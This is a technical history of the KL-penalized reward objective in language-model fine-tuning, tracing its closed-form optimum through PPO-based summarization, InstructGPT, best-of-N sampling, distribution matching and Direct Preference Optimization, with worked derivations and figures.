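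The squared loss that Olivecrona and colleagues used for molecules is the same expression with v fixed at zero, up to a constant factor. Their loss omits log Z, while the 2017 derivation includes a learned estimate of it.

The main result extends this calculation from one choice to a sequence of choices. A form of Q-learning with multi-step targets has the same average gradient as a policy-gradient method that also trains a value function. *A short variational proof of equivalence* (Richemond, 2017) gave a shorter proof within the year and added an inequality relating a policy's shortfall in reward to its KL divergence from the optimal policy.

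This equivalence requires the agent to choose its actions with the current policy. The dialogue models did not do this, so the equivalence doesn't make PPO interchangeable with their Q-learning. Schulman and colleagues explain that a one-step target is correct on average whichever policy chose the action, but a multi-step target is correct only if the current policy chose the actions. Sequence Tutor and the dialogue models used one-step targets.

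Even when the gradients are exactly equivalent, much remains to be tuned in practice. The derivation fixes the weight of the value error relative to the policy gradient at 1/β. Schulman and colleagues usually set β = 0.01 in their Atari experiments, which makes this weight 100, compared with 0.5 in their standard policy-gradient code. Both methods became unstable at 100, and the researchers had to rescale the gradients before the Q-learning version behaved like the policy-gradient one. Someone with a well-tuned policy-gradient program would therefore have had little reason to rewrite it as Q-learning.

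Policy-gradient programs in 2017 usually penalized divergence only at the current step, ignoring how an action affects the penalties at later steps. In their paper that year, Schulman and colleagues compare the penalty to one on "mental effort" and argue that a proper gradient must include these delayed effects. When they added the later penalties to the return on Atari games, scores were the same or possibly better, with settings they had tuned for the old version. The 2019 release accounts for the delayed effects automatically because it puts the log ratio into each token's reward.

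This shows that researchers at OpenAI understood the optimum well before the company applied the penalty to language. The 2019 team may not have learned it from this paper, which they do not cite. Schulman is not among the 2019 authors or the people they thank. They do cite Jaques and colleagues, who had derived the same optimum token by token.

### Why PPO?

Ziegler and colleagues don't argue for PPO or against Q-learning. Their survey of earlier work mentions without comment that the dialogue paper used the modified Q-learning of Sequence Tutor. They come closest to an explanation in the conclusion, where they write that they avoided task-specific techniques and got their results by "straightforwardly applying reward learning to language generation". This indicates a preference for general tools, but Q-learning is also a general tool, so any more specific reason for choosing PPO has to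 be inferred from what they did.

The computation needed to sample from π\* explains why they trained a policy, but not why they chose PPO, since a network trained by Q-learning or by imitating reweighted samples from ρ would also generate text in a single pass. Lambert explains that the source of the samples determines which KL divergence training minimizes. Imitating samples from a target distribution minimizes KL(π\*‖π), while reinforcement learning on the policy's own samples, with the penalty included, minimizes KL(π‖π\*).

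By the arithmetic above, 2 million samples from ρ at 10 nats are worth roughly 91 samples from π\*, which would have left imitation very little to train on. On-policy sampling avoids this problem because it samples from the policy, which moves toward π\* as it learns. In the example with normally distributed rewards, the optimum averages 4.47 standard deviations above the reference model, and ρ reaches that level once in 258,000 attempts. A policy that already averages 4.0 reaches it about once in three attempts. If the path from ρ to π\* were divided into ten equal steps, each would cover only 0.1 nats, and at that distance almost every sample is informative. A style run had about 1,950 batches for such steps.

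The policy also applies what it learns on one prompt to others. Many stories can end a scene with a smile, for instance, but reweighting has to find that continuation again for every story. This gives on-policy training an advantage over drawing every sample from the reference model. The advantage over Sequence Tutor is smaller, because Sequence Tutor also generated new melodies as it learned and kept the old ones for reuse.

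On-policy training was practical because a reward model replaced the human reactions that the dialogue team had needed. Once the reward model existed, each additional output required only computing time. In the OpenAI summarization experiments, a reward model trained on at most 60,000 labels scored 2 million outputs, or about 33 per label. In the style tasks with 5,000 labels, the ratio was 400 outputs per label.

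An experiment with the mock reward supports this division of labor. Ziegler and colleagues simulated a labeler who always picked the continuation with the highest classifier score, trained a reward model on those choices, and compared a policy trained with that reward model to one with direct access to the classifier. With 20,000 to 60,000 simulated comparisons, the first policy did nearly as well as the second, averaged over five runs of the small model. However, the simulated labeler never made mistakes, while human labelers on the real sentiment task agreed with one another on only 38% of questions. Random choices among the four options would agree 25% of the time.

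A reward model can score new outputs, which removed the main obstacle to on-policy training and made PPO possible. But it can score stored outputs just as well, so it made off-policy training no harder and doesn't explain why PPO was preferable.

A related reason for using PPO is that the labels have to cover the policy's outputs as the policy changes. When Ziegler and colleagues collected additional labels during training, they scheduled three quarters of them for the first half. PPO already generates the outputs to be labeled as part of training. It also discards each batch after use, so there are no old rewards to recompute when the reward model is retrained.

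Fresh labels helped, but it is uncertain by how much. For Reddit posts, labelers preferred the policy with online data collection 64% of the time according to the results table, but 71% according to the paper's introduction. For news, they preferred it 65% of the time. The researchers caution that results varied considerably between runs. They also found that fully online collection was difficult to debug and hurt data quality, so they recommended collecting a batch of labels, freezing the reward model, training the policy, and then collecting again. Any method that can generate text, including Q-learning, could supply outputs for labeling on this schedule, so the need for new labels favors PPO only slightly.

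The choice of γ = 1 may have mattered more. One-step Q-learning passes the final score backward one token at a time, relying on an estimate at each step. At γ = 0.5, the errors in these estimates can add up to at most twice the size of a single error. Without discounting, they can add up to 24 times that size over a 24-token continuation and 75 times over a 75-token summary. PPO can use the score of the completed output directly, so it depends less on these estimates. This is a good technical reason to prefer PPO for an undiscounted objective, though the paper doesn't mention it.

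The best-documented reason for choosing PPO is that code for it was already available. Ziegler and colleagues took theirs from Baselines, OpenAI's public collection of reinforcement learning programs, and left most settings at their defaults. Alec Radford, one of Ziegler's co-authors, had also co-written the original PPO paper and the Baselines code. GPT-2 already gave a probability for every possible next token, and PPO adjusts those probabilities. Ψ-learning would have required treating GPT-2's outputs as values and finding settings that worked without discounting.

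## From summarization to InstructGPT, 2020–2022

OpenAI's next summarization project kept PPO and the KL penalty but changed most of the rest of the setup. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. They put much of their effort into the labels, because in 2019 the labelers had rewarded copied sentences that the researchers did not consider good summaries.

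### A summarizer as the reference model

Ziegler and colleagues had mostly used the pretrained GPT-2 as ρ. Stiennon and colleagues first fine-tuned their language models on summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. They initialized the policy from the resulting summarizer and kept a frozen copy as the reference model. π\* only reweights what ρ already produces, and a supervised summarizer puts nearly all its probability on texts that at least look like summaries, so the reward is only needed to favor the good ones.

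The researchers also collected labels in large batches and retrained the reward model on all the labels gathered so far, as the 2019 paper had recommended. They called this the offline setting, although PPO still trained on-policy. They trained the labelers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the least accurate labelers. On a subset of the comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73%).

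Each label now compared two summaries instead of four. The reward model learns to predict the log odds that a labeler prefers one summary to the other:

r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) = log( P(y₁ preferred) / P(y₂ preferred) )

Stiennon and colleagues shifted the rewards so that the human-written summaries scored 0 on average but did not rescale them, whereas Ziegler and colleagues had rescaled theirs to a variance of 1. The β values in the two papers are therefore not comparable, but β is easier to interpret on the newer scale. Under π\*, the odds of one summary against another are their odds under ρ multiplied by exp((r₁ − r₂)/β), which is the labelers' odds of preferring the first summary raised to the power 1/β. The main runs used β = 0.05, so the power is 20. If labelers prefer one summary 55% of the time, their odds are 1.22 to 1, and π\* multiplies that summary's odds under ρ by about 55.

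The reward that PPO maximizes has the same form as in 2019, r − β·log(π/ρ). Stiennon and colleagues give two purposes for the penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus that encourages exploration and keeps the policy from collapsing to a single mode, and it keeps the outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. The penalty no longer served its third purpose from 2019, defining the task. Labelers now judged whole summaries and not only their style, so the reward model could learn to give incoherent summaries low scores.

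A third change was to give PPO's value function, which predicts the reward still to come, its own network. In 2019 it shared a network with the policy, so every update to it also altered the policy. Stiennon and colleagues used a separate network of the same size, initialized as a copy of the reward model, to stop value updates from partly destroying the pretrained policy early in training. In their comparison of the two designs, separate networks earned clearly more reward, but they require memory for another large network.

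If the policy reached π\*, the closed form implies that the expected penalized reward after a partial summary s would equal the soft value V(s) from the first section. PPO's value network would then be estimating the same quantity that Sequence Tutor learned. PPO uses this estimate mainly to reduce the noise in its updates, while Sequence Tutor derived the policy from it.

Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. Part of the advantage came from the fine-tuned models writing longer summaries within the length limit. Correcting for this lowers the preference by about 5 percentage points, but labelers would still have preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries about 65% of the time.

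The copying did not return. Word-pair overlap between summaries and their posts was 46.0% for the larger model after reinforcement learning, compared with 48.9% for the supervised model. The form of the penalty was unchanged, so the better labels, the new reference model or the larger networks must explain the improvement. Stiennon and colleagues changed all three at once, so their results do not isolate the effect of any one.

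### How far the policies moved

An appendix lists β and the resulting KL divergence from the supervised summarizer for six policies. The researchers trained four successive reward models, and the table below numbers them in order.

| Policy size | Reward model | β | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 1 | 0.35 | 1.8 |
| 1.3 billion | 3 | 0.10 | 3.8 |
| 1.3 billion | 3 | 0.07 | 9.4 |
| 1.3 billion | 3 | 0.05 | 19.0 |
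| 1.3 billion | 4 (final) | 0.05 | 18.0 |
| 6.7 billion | 4 (final) | 0.05 | 14.0 |

Multiplying the last two columns gives the total penalty, which is below one unit of reward in every row. When two summaries differ by one unit of reward, labelers prefer the higher-scoring one 73% of the time.

The three policies trained on the third reward model differ only in β. If the rewards of the possible summaries of a post are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the KL divergence of π\* is σ²/(2β²), so halving β should quadruple it. Lowering β from 0.10 to 0.05 multiplied the divergence by five, which is close to this prediction but doesn't show that the policies reached π\*. A divergence of 19 nats at β = 0.05 matches the formula only if σ is about 0.31. If the rewards varied more than that, training stopped short of the optimum. Best-of-N, discussed below, is a better test.

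### Optimizing until the summaries get worse

The second reason for the penalty assumes that a policy can change so much that its reward model's scores become unreliable. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by training policies against the third reward model with a range of β values and having labelers compare their summaries to the human-written ones. The summaries improved with light optimization. As β fell further, labelers liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the model's scores became negatively correlated with human preferences.

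One of these policies had a KL divergence of 250 nats from the supervised summarizer. With at most 48 tokens per summary, that is at least 5.2 nats per token, which makes a typical token about 180 times more probable under the policy than under ρ. A divergence of 19 nats over the same 48 tokens is 0.4 nats per token, or a factor of 1.5.

The experiment distinguishes two failures that look alike from the outside. A policy may fall short of π\* because PPO did not fully optimize it. Or it may come close to π\* and still write bad summaries, because the objective uses the reward model's score rather than the labelers' judgments. Better optimization fixes the first failure but worsens the second. In the mock sentiment task of 2019, the classifier was the reward by definition, so distance from the optimum was a fair measure of success. That is no longer true with a learned reward, and a larger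 β can produce better summaries even though it lowers the reward at the optimum. Later studies measured more systematically how quality declines with overoptimization.

Collecting labels in batches provided a second defense. Before training the final reward model, the researchers collected comparisons of summaries from the three policies trained against the third reward model. In 8,665 of these comparisons, both summaries came from the same policy. The final reward model was therefore trained on human judgments of summaries from policies as far as 19 nats from the supervised summarizer, and the two final policies stopped at 18 and 14 nats. Equal distances do not guarantee similar texts, since a policy can drift in many directions.

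### Best-of-N

Stiennon and colleagues also used best-of-N sampling, which involves no reinforcement learning. They sampled N summaries of a post from the supervised model, scored them with the reward model and kept the highest-scoring one. They call the result a "mildly optimized" policy. They used it to produce some of the summaries for labeling and, with N as high as 2,048, to study how quality changes as optimization increases.

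Like the estimate of the optimum in 2019, best-of-N needs only samples from ρ and their rewards. Its KL divergence from ρ has a simple formula:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

To derive it, give every possible summary a rank u, the share of ρ's outputs that score lower. Assume that ties are negligible and that each individual summary is rare. The rank of a single draw from ρ is then equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of N draws has a rank below u only if all N draws do, which has probability uᴺ. Differentiating gives the density N·uᴺ⁻¹, compared with a density of 1 for a single draw. So best-of-N multiplies the probability of a summary with rank u by

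π_N(y|x) / ρ(y|x) = N·uᴺ⁻¹

The logarithm of this ratio is log N + (N − 1)·log u, and the KL divergence is its average over best-of-N's own outputs. The average of log u is

∫₀¹ log u · N·uᴺ⁻¹ du = −1/N

and substituting this gives the formula. It yields 1.2 nats for N = 8, 3.2 for N = 64 and 5.2 for N = 512, the values that Stiennon and colleagues list. Even 2,048 samples reach only 6.6 nats.

When N is large, the second term is almost exactly one, so each further nat requires 2.7 times as many samples. The sentiment policies of 2019 had a target of 10 nats. Best-of-N reaches that when log N is about 11, which means drawing about 60,000 samples for every continuation. It would need 3.3 million to reach the 14 nats of the larger summarization policy.

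The formula overestimates the divergence when the number of possible outputs is limited. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) therefore lists log N − (N − 1)/N as an upper bound. In the three-output example from the first section, best-of-10 has a true divergence of 1.22 nats, while the formula gives 1.40. The gap grows with N because the divergence cannot exceed 3.0 nats, the value for a policy that always writes the third output. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proposes estimating the divergence from the probabilities that ρ gives to the selected outputs. For summaries of dozens of tokens, which a model rarely repeats exactly, the formula should be accurate unless N is enormous.

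The same table also gives a bound of N − 1 − log N on the divergence in the other direction, KL(ρ‖π_N). For N = 512 this is about 505 nats, nearly a hundred times the 5.2 nats of KL(π_N‖ρ), because best-of-512 almost never selects a summary from the lower half of the ranking.

### How best-of-N differs from the optimum

Best-of-N depends only on the order of the rewards, so any transformation that preserves the order leaves the result unchanged, which Stiennon and colleagues count among its advantages. π\* also depends on the size of the differences between rewards. If the third output in the example scored 30 instead of 3, best-of-10 would produce it exactly as often as before, but π\* at β = 1 would produce almost nothing else. If a reward model gives one strange summary an extremely high score, best-of-N can make it at most N times more probable, whereas π\* has no such fixed limit.

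π\* earns the highest average reward possible at a given KL divergence. In the example, best-of-10 chooses the three outputs with probabilities of 0.03, 0.57 and 0.40, for an average reward of 1.77. With β set to about 0.78, π\* has the same divergence of 1.22 nats, but its probabilities are 0.18, 0.23 and 0.60 and its average reward is 2.02. It produces both the worst and the best outputs more often than best-of-10 does.

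When there are many possible outputs, the average reward from best-of-N is usually only slightly below that of the optimal policy π\* with the same KL divergence from the reference model. If rewards are normally distributed, best-of-8 averages 1.42 standard deviations above the reference model's mean, and the optimum averages 1.55. At N = 512 the figures are 3.04 and 3.24. Best-of-N is a useful approximation of π\* for divergences up to a few nats, beyond which it needs too many samples to be practical.

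It can also show whether PPO reached the optimum. Stiennon and colleagues found that labelers judged best-of-N and PPO policies with the same average reward to be similar in quality, but that the PPO policy was farther from the supervised model in KL divergence. No policy can earn π\*'s reward at a smaller divergence than π\* has. Best-of-N earned the same reward as the PPO policies at a smaller divergence, so the PPO policies were not optimal for any value of β. The researchers do not draw this conclusion, which requires both divergences to be measured from the same model, and they may not have been. The researchers drew the best-of-N samples at a temperature of 0.7, so the formula gives the divergence from the supervised model at that temperature. If they measured PPO's divergence at a temperature of 1, the comparison favors best-of-N.

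If the conclusion holds, it is consistent with the gap Ziegler and colleagues had found between PPO and the estimated optimum. It also suggests that a policy's KL divergence is a poor guide to how much the policy has gained from optimization, since some of PPO's movement away from ρ evidently did not increase reward.

### InstructGPT's objective

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model with up to 175 billion parameters, to produce the InstructGPT models. The researchers used prompts that customers had sent to OpenAI's models, which covered many tasks rather than one, from brainstorming and rewriting to questions about code. Labelers wrote example responses for supervised fine-tuning, then ranked between four and nine model outputs per prompt. The researchers used pairs of ranked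 outputs to train a reward model in the same way as for summaries.

The full objective has three parts. In the notation used here it is

J(π) = E_π[ r(x,y) − β·log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ) ] + α·E_D[ log π(z) ]

The first two terms are the reward and the KL penalty, which the program again applies token by token. In the third term, z is a piece of text from D, GPT-3's pretraining data, and α is the term's weight. Ouyang and colleagues call this weight γ, but this report already uses γ for the discount factor. They set β = 0.02 and α = 27.8 and used no discounting.

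At β = 0.02, the labelers' odds enter π\* to the 50th power. If labelers prefer one response to another 55% of the time, the odds of producing it rather than the other are about 23,000 times higher under π\* than under ρ, compared with 55 times higher in the summarization runs. With a penalty this small, the final policy depends heavily on how far training moves toward π\*.

The reference model was GPT-3 fine-tuned for two passes over the example responses, with 10% pretraining data mixed in. The policy started as a copy of it. Training used 256,000 responses to about 31,000 different prompts, in 500 batches. PPO made one pass over each batch, compared with four in the summarization runs, so training was even closer to strictly on-policy.

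Ouyang and colleagues give only one purpose for the penalty, to "mitigate overoptimization of the reward model". They also varied the penalty coefficient β with the pretraining term present. Labelers rated the responses best when β was around 0.01 to 0.02, and poorly when it was 0 or 2. The poor result at β = 0 shows that the pretraining term could not replace the penalty.

Labelers preferred outputs from the largest InstructGPT model to those from the original GPT-3 85% of the time. They even preferred outputs from the 1.3-billion-parameter version to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Training the largest model with PPO and the pretraining term took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3.

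### What the pretraining term does

Without the pretraining term, the models got worse at tasks unrelated to the customers' prompts. The table shows results for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included a few solved examples. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension, HellaSwag tests the ability to choose the most sensible continuation of a text, and the last row is the BLEU score for French-to-English translation.

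| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Supervised model | PPO | PPO with pretraining term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1% | 74.1% | 75.9% | 82.0% |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether a stronger KL penalty would restore the lost abilities by holding the policy closer to the model that still had them. Using the 1.3-billion-parameter model, they set α to zero, made the original GPT-3 the reference model and raised β as high as 2.0, a hundred times its usual value. Scores on SQuADv2 and DROP never fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply. A pretraining weight of 20 or more undid the losses on these two benchmarks while reducing the reward only slightly.

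The failure at β = 2.0 is consistent with the formula for π\*. At that setting, labelers' odds enter π\* only as a square root, so the optimum should respond to customers' prompts almost as GPT-3 would. This does not guarantee similar behavior on other prompts, because the penalty is averaged over the policy's own responses to customers' prompts, which include no passages from DROP and little French. A change in the network's weights that leaves those responses alone can still damage performance elsewhere without increasing the penalty. The policy also started from a supervised model that had already moved away from GPT-3, and training may have ended before it returned.

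The pretraining term measures behavior on the other texts directly. For every response it sampled, the program processed eight pieces of pretraining text and adjusted the weights to make them more probable. The two terms differ in direction as well as in the texts they cover. Up to a constant that does not depend on the policy,

E_D[ log π(z) ] = −KL(D‖π)

so the pretraining term penalizes the divergence from the data to the policy. This rises steeply if the policy gives a very low probability to anything that occurs in the data, whereas KL(π‖ρ) can stay small.

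In theory, the new term hardly changes the optimum for the customers' prompts. If π could be any distribution, it could follow π\* on those prompts and reproduce the pretraining data everywhere else, and the two goals would conflict only where a web page began like a customer's prompt. A real network uses the same weights for both, so the updates interfere, and α determines which goal takes priority. The term is needed only because of this interference, which the closed form leaves out.

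Mixing in pretraining data only partly reversed the losses on benchmarks. When Ouyang and colleagues trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model for twice as long, its scores on SQuADv2 and DROP fell from above GPT-3's to slightly below. Without solved examples in the prompt, the largest model still scored only 15.2 on DROP, against 27.5 for GPT-3. The supervised model had scored 15.8, so most of that loss came before reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues also caution that the pretraining data may bring back undesirable behavior found in it.

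### The optimum and PPO in the two papers

Neither paper gives the closed-form optimum in its main text or training appendices. Estimating the optimal reward as in 2019 takes about exp(KL) samples, which would have meant about 1.2 million per post for the larger summarization policy and 180 million for the policy at 19 nats. Stiennon and colleagues compared PPO with best-of-N instead, and they were more interested in whether people liked the summaries than in how much reward was left to gain. The number of samples required and this difference in focus are both plausible reasons for leaving out the formula, though neither paper gives a reason.

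Ignorance is an unlikely explanation. Six of the nine people who wrote the summarization paper had co-written the 2019 paper that printed the formula, including Ziegler, Stiennon and Paul Christiano, who led the 2020 team. Christiano and Jeff Wu also co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, as did John Schulman, who was first author on the 2017 paper that derived the optimum with its normalizing constant. Both teams therefore had members who knew the formula, though they may not have had it in mind while designing the training.

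Later papers credited different sources for the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues cite the 2019 dialogue paper by Jaques and her team. They mention Sequence Tutor and RL Tuner only in a survey of work that uses reinforcement learning to optimize automatic scores, and do not say that these methods already contained the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues cite Stiennon and colleagues for the penalty and list the dialogue paper among earlier uses of human feedback. A reader who started from InstructGPT would have had to follow citations back through two papers to learn that the penalty was first introduced with a derivation of the optimum and an off-policy algorithm.

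The papers don't argue for PPO over other reinforcement learning algorithms either. Stiennon et al. present their method as a continuation of two earlier projects, including the one by Ziegler et al., and Ouyang et al. follow Stiennon et al. The closest they come to giving a reason is a remark in the summarization paper's appendix that best-of-N is an inefficient optimization technique. As in 2019, this is a reason to train a policy but not to prefer PPO.

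Efficiency also has to be weighed against the compute used in training. Fine-tuning the larger summarization model with PPO took about 320 GPU-days, which Stiennon and colleagues list as a limitation. Each run sampled a million summaries, as many as best-of-512 sampling would generate for about 1,950 posts.

Ouyang and colleagues write that many algorithms other than PPO could train policies on the same data, perhaps with better results. Their examples include expert iteration, which searches for good outputs and trains the model to imitate them, and a simpler method that imitates a subset of the outputs labelers had compared.

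## From knowing the optimum to training on it directly, 2020–2023

Between 2019 and 2022, OpenAI trained several sets of models toward π\* but used its formula only once, as a standard for comparison. Over the same years, researchers at Naver Labs Europe, part of the Korean internet company Naver, started with a formula for the distribution they wanted and then looked for a way to train on it. In 2023, a Stanford team found that the formula for π\* can replace both the reward model and the reinforcement learning when the data are human comparisons.

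### Writing down the target first

*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) presents a method that lets developers specify how often a model's outputs should have certain properties. For instance, a developer can require that every text be about sports and that half mention a female character. An ordinary reward can't express the second requirement, because it scores one text at a time.

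Many distributions satisfy such demands. Khalifa and colleagues choose the one with the smallest KL divergence from the pretrained model, which has the form

p(y) = ρ(y)·exp( Σ_i λ_i·φ_i(y) ) / Z

where φ_i(y) is 1 if the text has property i and 0 if it doesn't, and λ_i is a weight. This is π\* with the weighted sum in place of r/β. With a KL penalty, developers choose β and accept whatever average reward results. Here they choose the averages and compute the weights. In the three-output example, demanding an average reward of 1.55 gives a weight of 1 and therefore the same distribution as β = 1.

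To find the weights, Khalifa and colleagues sample texts from GPT-2, reweight them, and adjust each λ until the reweighted averages match the demands. Ziegler and colleagues had estimated the optimal reward with the same kind of reweighting. But a formula with known weights still isn't a text generator, so the second step trains a policy to imitate p by minimizing KL(p‖π). Since nobody can sample from p directly, the samples come from another model q, and each one counts in proportion to p(y)/q(y):

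∇KL(p‖π) = −E_q[ (p(y)/q(y))·∇log π(y) ]

At first q is GPT-2. Whenever the policy appears to be closer to p than q is, a copy of the policy replaces q. Training is thus off-policy, but q, the source of the samples, follows the policy. Replacing q helps when the desired property is rare. If one GPT-2 text in a thousand has it, the other 999 contribute nothing to the first policy updates, but a later q produces such texts more often.

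The program leaves out Z. Because these models generate without a prompt, Z only scales every update by the same factor. If the models used prompts, each prompt would have its own Z(x), and leaving it out would give some prompts more influence than others.

The paper reports better results than strong baselines in meeting the demands while staying close to GPT-2, and faster convergence when q follows the policy. It minimizes KL(p‖π), whereas reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimizes the divergence in the opposite direction. Both divergences are zero only at the target, but they can differ for any other policy. In the three-output example at β = 0.5, the policy that always writes the third output has a KL(π‖π\*) of only 0.12 nats, but KL(π\*‖π) is infinite because the policy never writes the other two.

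In *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) show how the two approaches are related by proving that maximizing the penalized reward is the same as minimizing KL(π‖π\*). The KL penalty therefore also amounts to matching a target, using the policy's own samples. They present the proof as their own, although Schulman and colleagues had derived the underlying identity in 2017. They note in a footnote that Ziegler and colleagues mention the optimum "without reference or derivation".

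The comparison also led to a practical improvement. Write P(y) for the unnormalized weight, so that p = P/Z. If the samples come from the policy, the update for matching p looks like a policy gradient with a reward of P(y)/π(y). But it can't be maximizing that reward, because the average of P/π under π is Z for every policy. Korbak and colleagues subtract this average from each reward, a standard technique in reinforcement learning. Once the policy matches p, P/π equals Z for every output, so the subtraction makes each update exactly zero. Without it, individual samples keep changing the policy, much as they do in REINVENT, where log Z is missing. In experiments on topic, sentiment and gender balance, the subtraction improved how well the policies met the demands, made training more stable with small batches, and reduced the number of samples needed.

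### The penalty as Bayesian inference

In their other paper of 2022, on Bayesian inference, Korbak and colleagues write that the motivation for the KL penalty is "not widely understood" despite the method's popularity. They propose reading the formula for π\* as Bayes' rule. The reference model ρ is the prior, the factor exp(r/β) is the evidence that the reward provides, and π\* is the posterior, the prior updated on that evidence. On this reading, PPO with a KL penalty performs variational inference, adjusting a model to be as close as possible to a posterior that one cannot sample from. The quantity it minimizes is again KL(π‖π\*), on the policy's own samples. The paper reports no experiments.

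The description "not widely understood" is plausible for the people who used the method in 2022. The InstructGPT paper gives one purpose for the penalty, while the 2019 paper had given three. But the description doesn't fit the people who introduced the penalty, since Jaques and colleagues had derived the optimum from the penalized objective in 2017. The main text of the Bayesian paper cites Sequence Tutor for the objective and the name "conservative fine-tuning", but not for that derivation.

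The Bayesian reading is most useful because it separates choosing a target from approximating it. The two failures of the summarization policies above, a bad target and incomplete optimization, correspond to these two problems. Several methods can approximate the same target. One is to discard unacceptable outputs and sample again, which is also a form of inference but requires no training.

Korbak and colleagues go further and doubt that reinforcement learning is the right framework. They argue that reinforcement learning without the penalty makes models degenerate, while Khalifa and colleagues' distribution-matching method, which is not reinforcement learning, works about as well as reinforcement learning with the penalty. They conclude that both methods succeed because they minimize a divergence. This is good evidence that the penalty matters, but weak evidence about which algorithm best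 approximates π\*. The dispute is also partly about what the term "reinforcement learning" covers, because KL-control had included the penalty in its objective from the start.

They acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on choosing settings and does not yet explain why reward during training grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, as Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had found. The closed form suggests a partial explanation. If the reference model's rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the average reward under π\* exceeds the reference model's by s·√(2·KL), the same square-root relationship. This would carry over to trained policies only if, at each point in training, the policy is close to the optimum for some β.

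### Direct Preference Optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the same objective as OpenAI and derive its optimum in an appendix. Z(x) is expensive to estimate, they note, which makes the formula hard to use as it stands. So they solve it for the reward:

r(x,y) = β·log( π\*(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ) + β·log Z(x)

Schulman and colleagues had already used this equation in 2017, with a learned number in place of β·log Z, and REINVENT's squared loss is based on the same equation without that term. Both methods compare the right-hand side with a known score, so they have to estimate β·log Z or let its effects average out over fresh samples.

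Human comparisons don't provide scores. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the usual assumption and the one behind the summarization reward models, they reveal only the difference r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂), which is the log odds that a person prefers y₁ to y₂. Both outputs answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β·log Z(x), and subtracting one from the other removes it. What remains is

m = β·log( π(y₁|x) / ρ(y₁|x) ) − β·log( π(y₂|x) / ρ(y₂|x) )

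P(y₁ preferred) = 1 / ( 1 + exp(−m) )

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy to maximize the probability this formula assigns to the choices people made. For a comparison in which y₁ won, the loss is −log P(y₁ preferred). Computing this loss requires the probabilities of the two compared texts under two models. DPO does not sample from the policy during training, train a separate reward model or compute Z.

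In the three-output example with β = 1, log(π\*/ρ) is −0.87 for the first output, 0.13 for the second and 2.13 for the third. Each value is the output's true reward (0, 1 or 3) minus log Z, which is 0.87. Log Z cancels when two outputs are compared, so the third output scores 3 higher than the first on either scale, and a person whose choices follow the model prefers it 95.3% of the time.

The gradient of the loss raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, scaled by β and by the probability that the current policy assigns to the wrong order. When training starts, π equals ρ and this probability is 0.5 for every pair. At π\*, it is 0.047 when the third output beats the first and 0.953 when it loses. The third output loses less often than it wins by the same proportion, so the opposing updates cancel on average and training stops there. Rafailov and colleagues found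 that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

The balance depends on some disagreement among the labels. If every labeler prefers the same output in a pair, the loss for that pair keeps falling as m grows, whatever the value of β. A reward model fitted to the same labels has the same problem, but its rewards are finite when its training ends, so the KL penalty can then limit how far the policy moves.

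Rafailov and colleagues also prove that treating log-ratios as rewards does not rule out any possible set of preferences. Subtracting β·log Z(x) from any reward does not change the optimal policy or any comparison between responses to the same prompt, and it makes the normalizing constant 1. A language model's probabilities sum to 1, so its log-ratios always have this form. With such a reward, the log Z term missing from REINVENT would have been zero.

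The comparisons usually come from the reference model or a similar one, so the training is off-policy. With models of up to 6 billion parameters, the paper reports results that match or beat PPO's on sentiment, summarization and dialogue. The closed form, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes as the method's key idea, had been in print for years when the paper appeared.

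### The same step with the equations of 2019

The substitution also works in Ziegler and colleagues' four-way formula, in which output b wins with probability exp(r_b)/Σ_i exp(r_i). Write π_i and ρ_i for the probabilities of the i-th output under the two models. Solving the optimum for the reward gives

exp(r_i) = Z(x)^β·( π_i/ρ_i )^β

All four outputs share the factor Z(x)^β, which therefore cancels:

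P(b) = ( π_b/ρ_b )^β / Σ_i ( π_i/ρ_i )^β

Minimizing −log P(b) over the labels would train the policy directly. In the three-output example, both versions of the formula predict that people pick the third output 84% of the time. An appendix to the DPO paper contains a more general version for complete rankings, and its first factor is this formula.

A 2019 paper by Ziegler and colleagues therefore contained both ingredients. It gives the four-way loss, without the minus sign it needs, in the description of the method, and the optimum a few pages later in the mock sentiment experiment. Their rescaling of rewards to a variance of 1 would only have changed which value of β corresponds to which policy.

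This loss is a later reconstruction that Ziegler and colleagues did not write down, and the algebra doesn't show that it would have worked with the models and labels of the time. For the sentiment task, 5,000 labels cover 20,000 continuations, four per prompt, all from the reference model. At the target of 10 nats, finding a typical output of π\* takes about 22,000 samples per prompt, so the labels would almost never have included one. The policy would have had to learn to write much better continuations from comparisons of ordinary ones. The reward model had to generalize from the same labels, but only to recognize good text, which PPO then searched for with 2 million continuations. By comparison, the dialogue data in the DPO experiments contained 170,000 labeled conversations.

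### Whom the DPO paper credits

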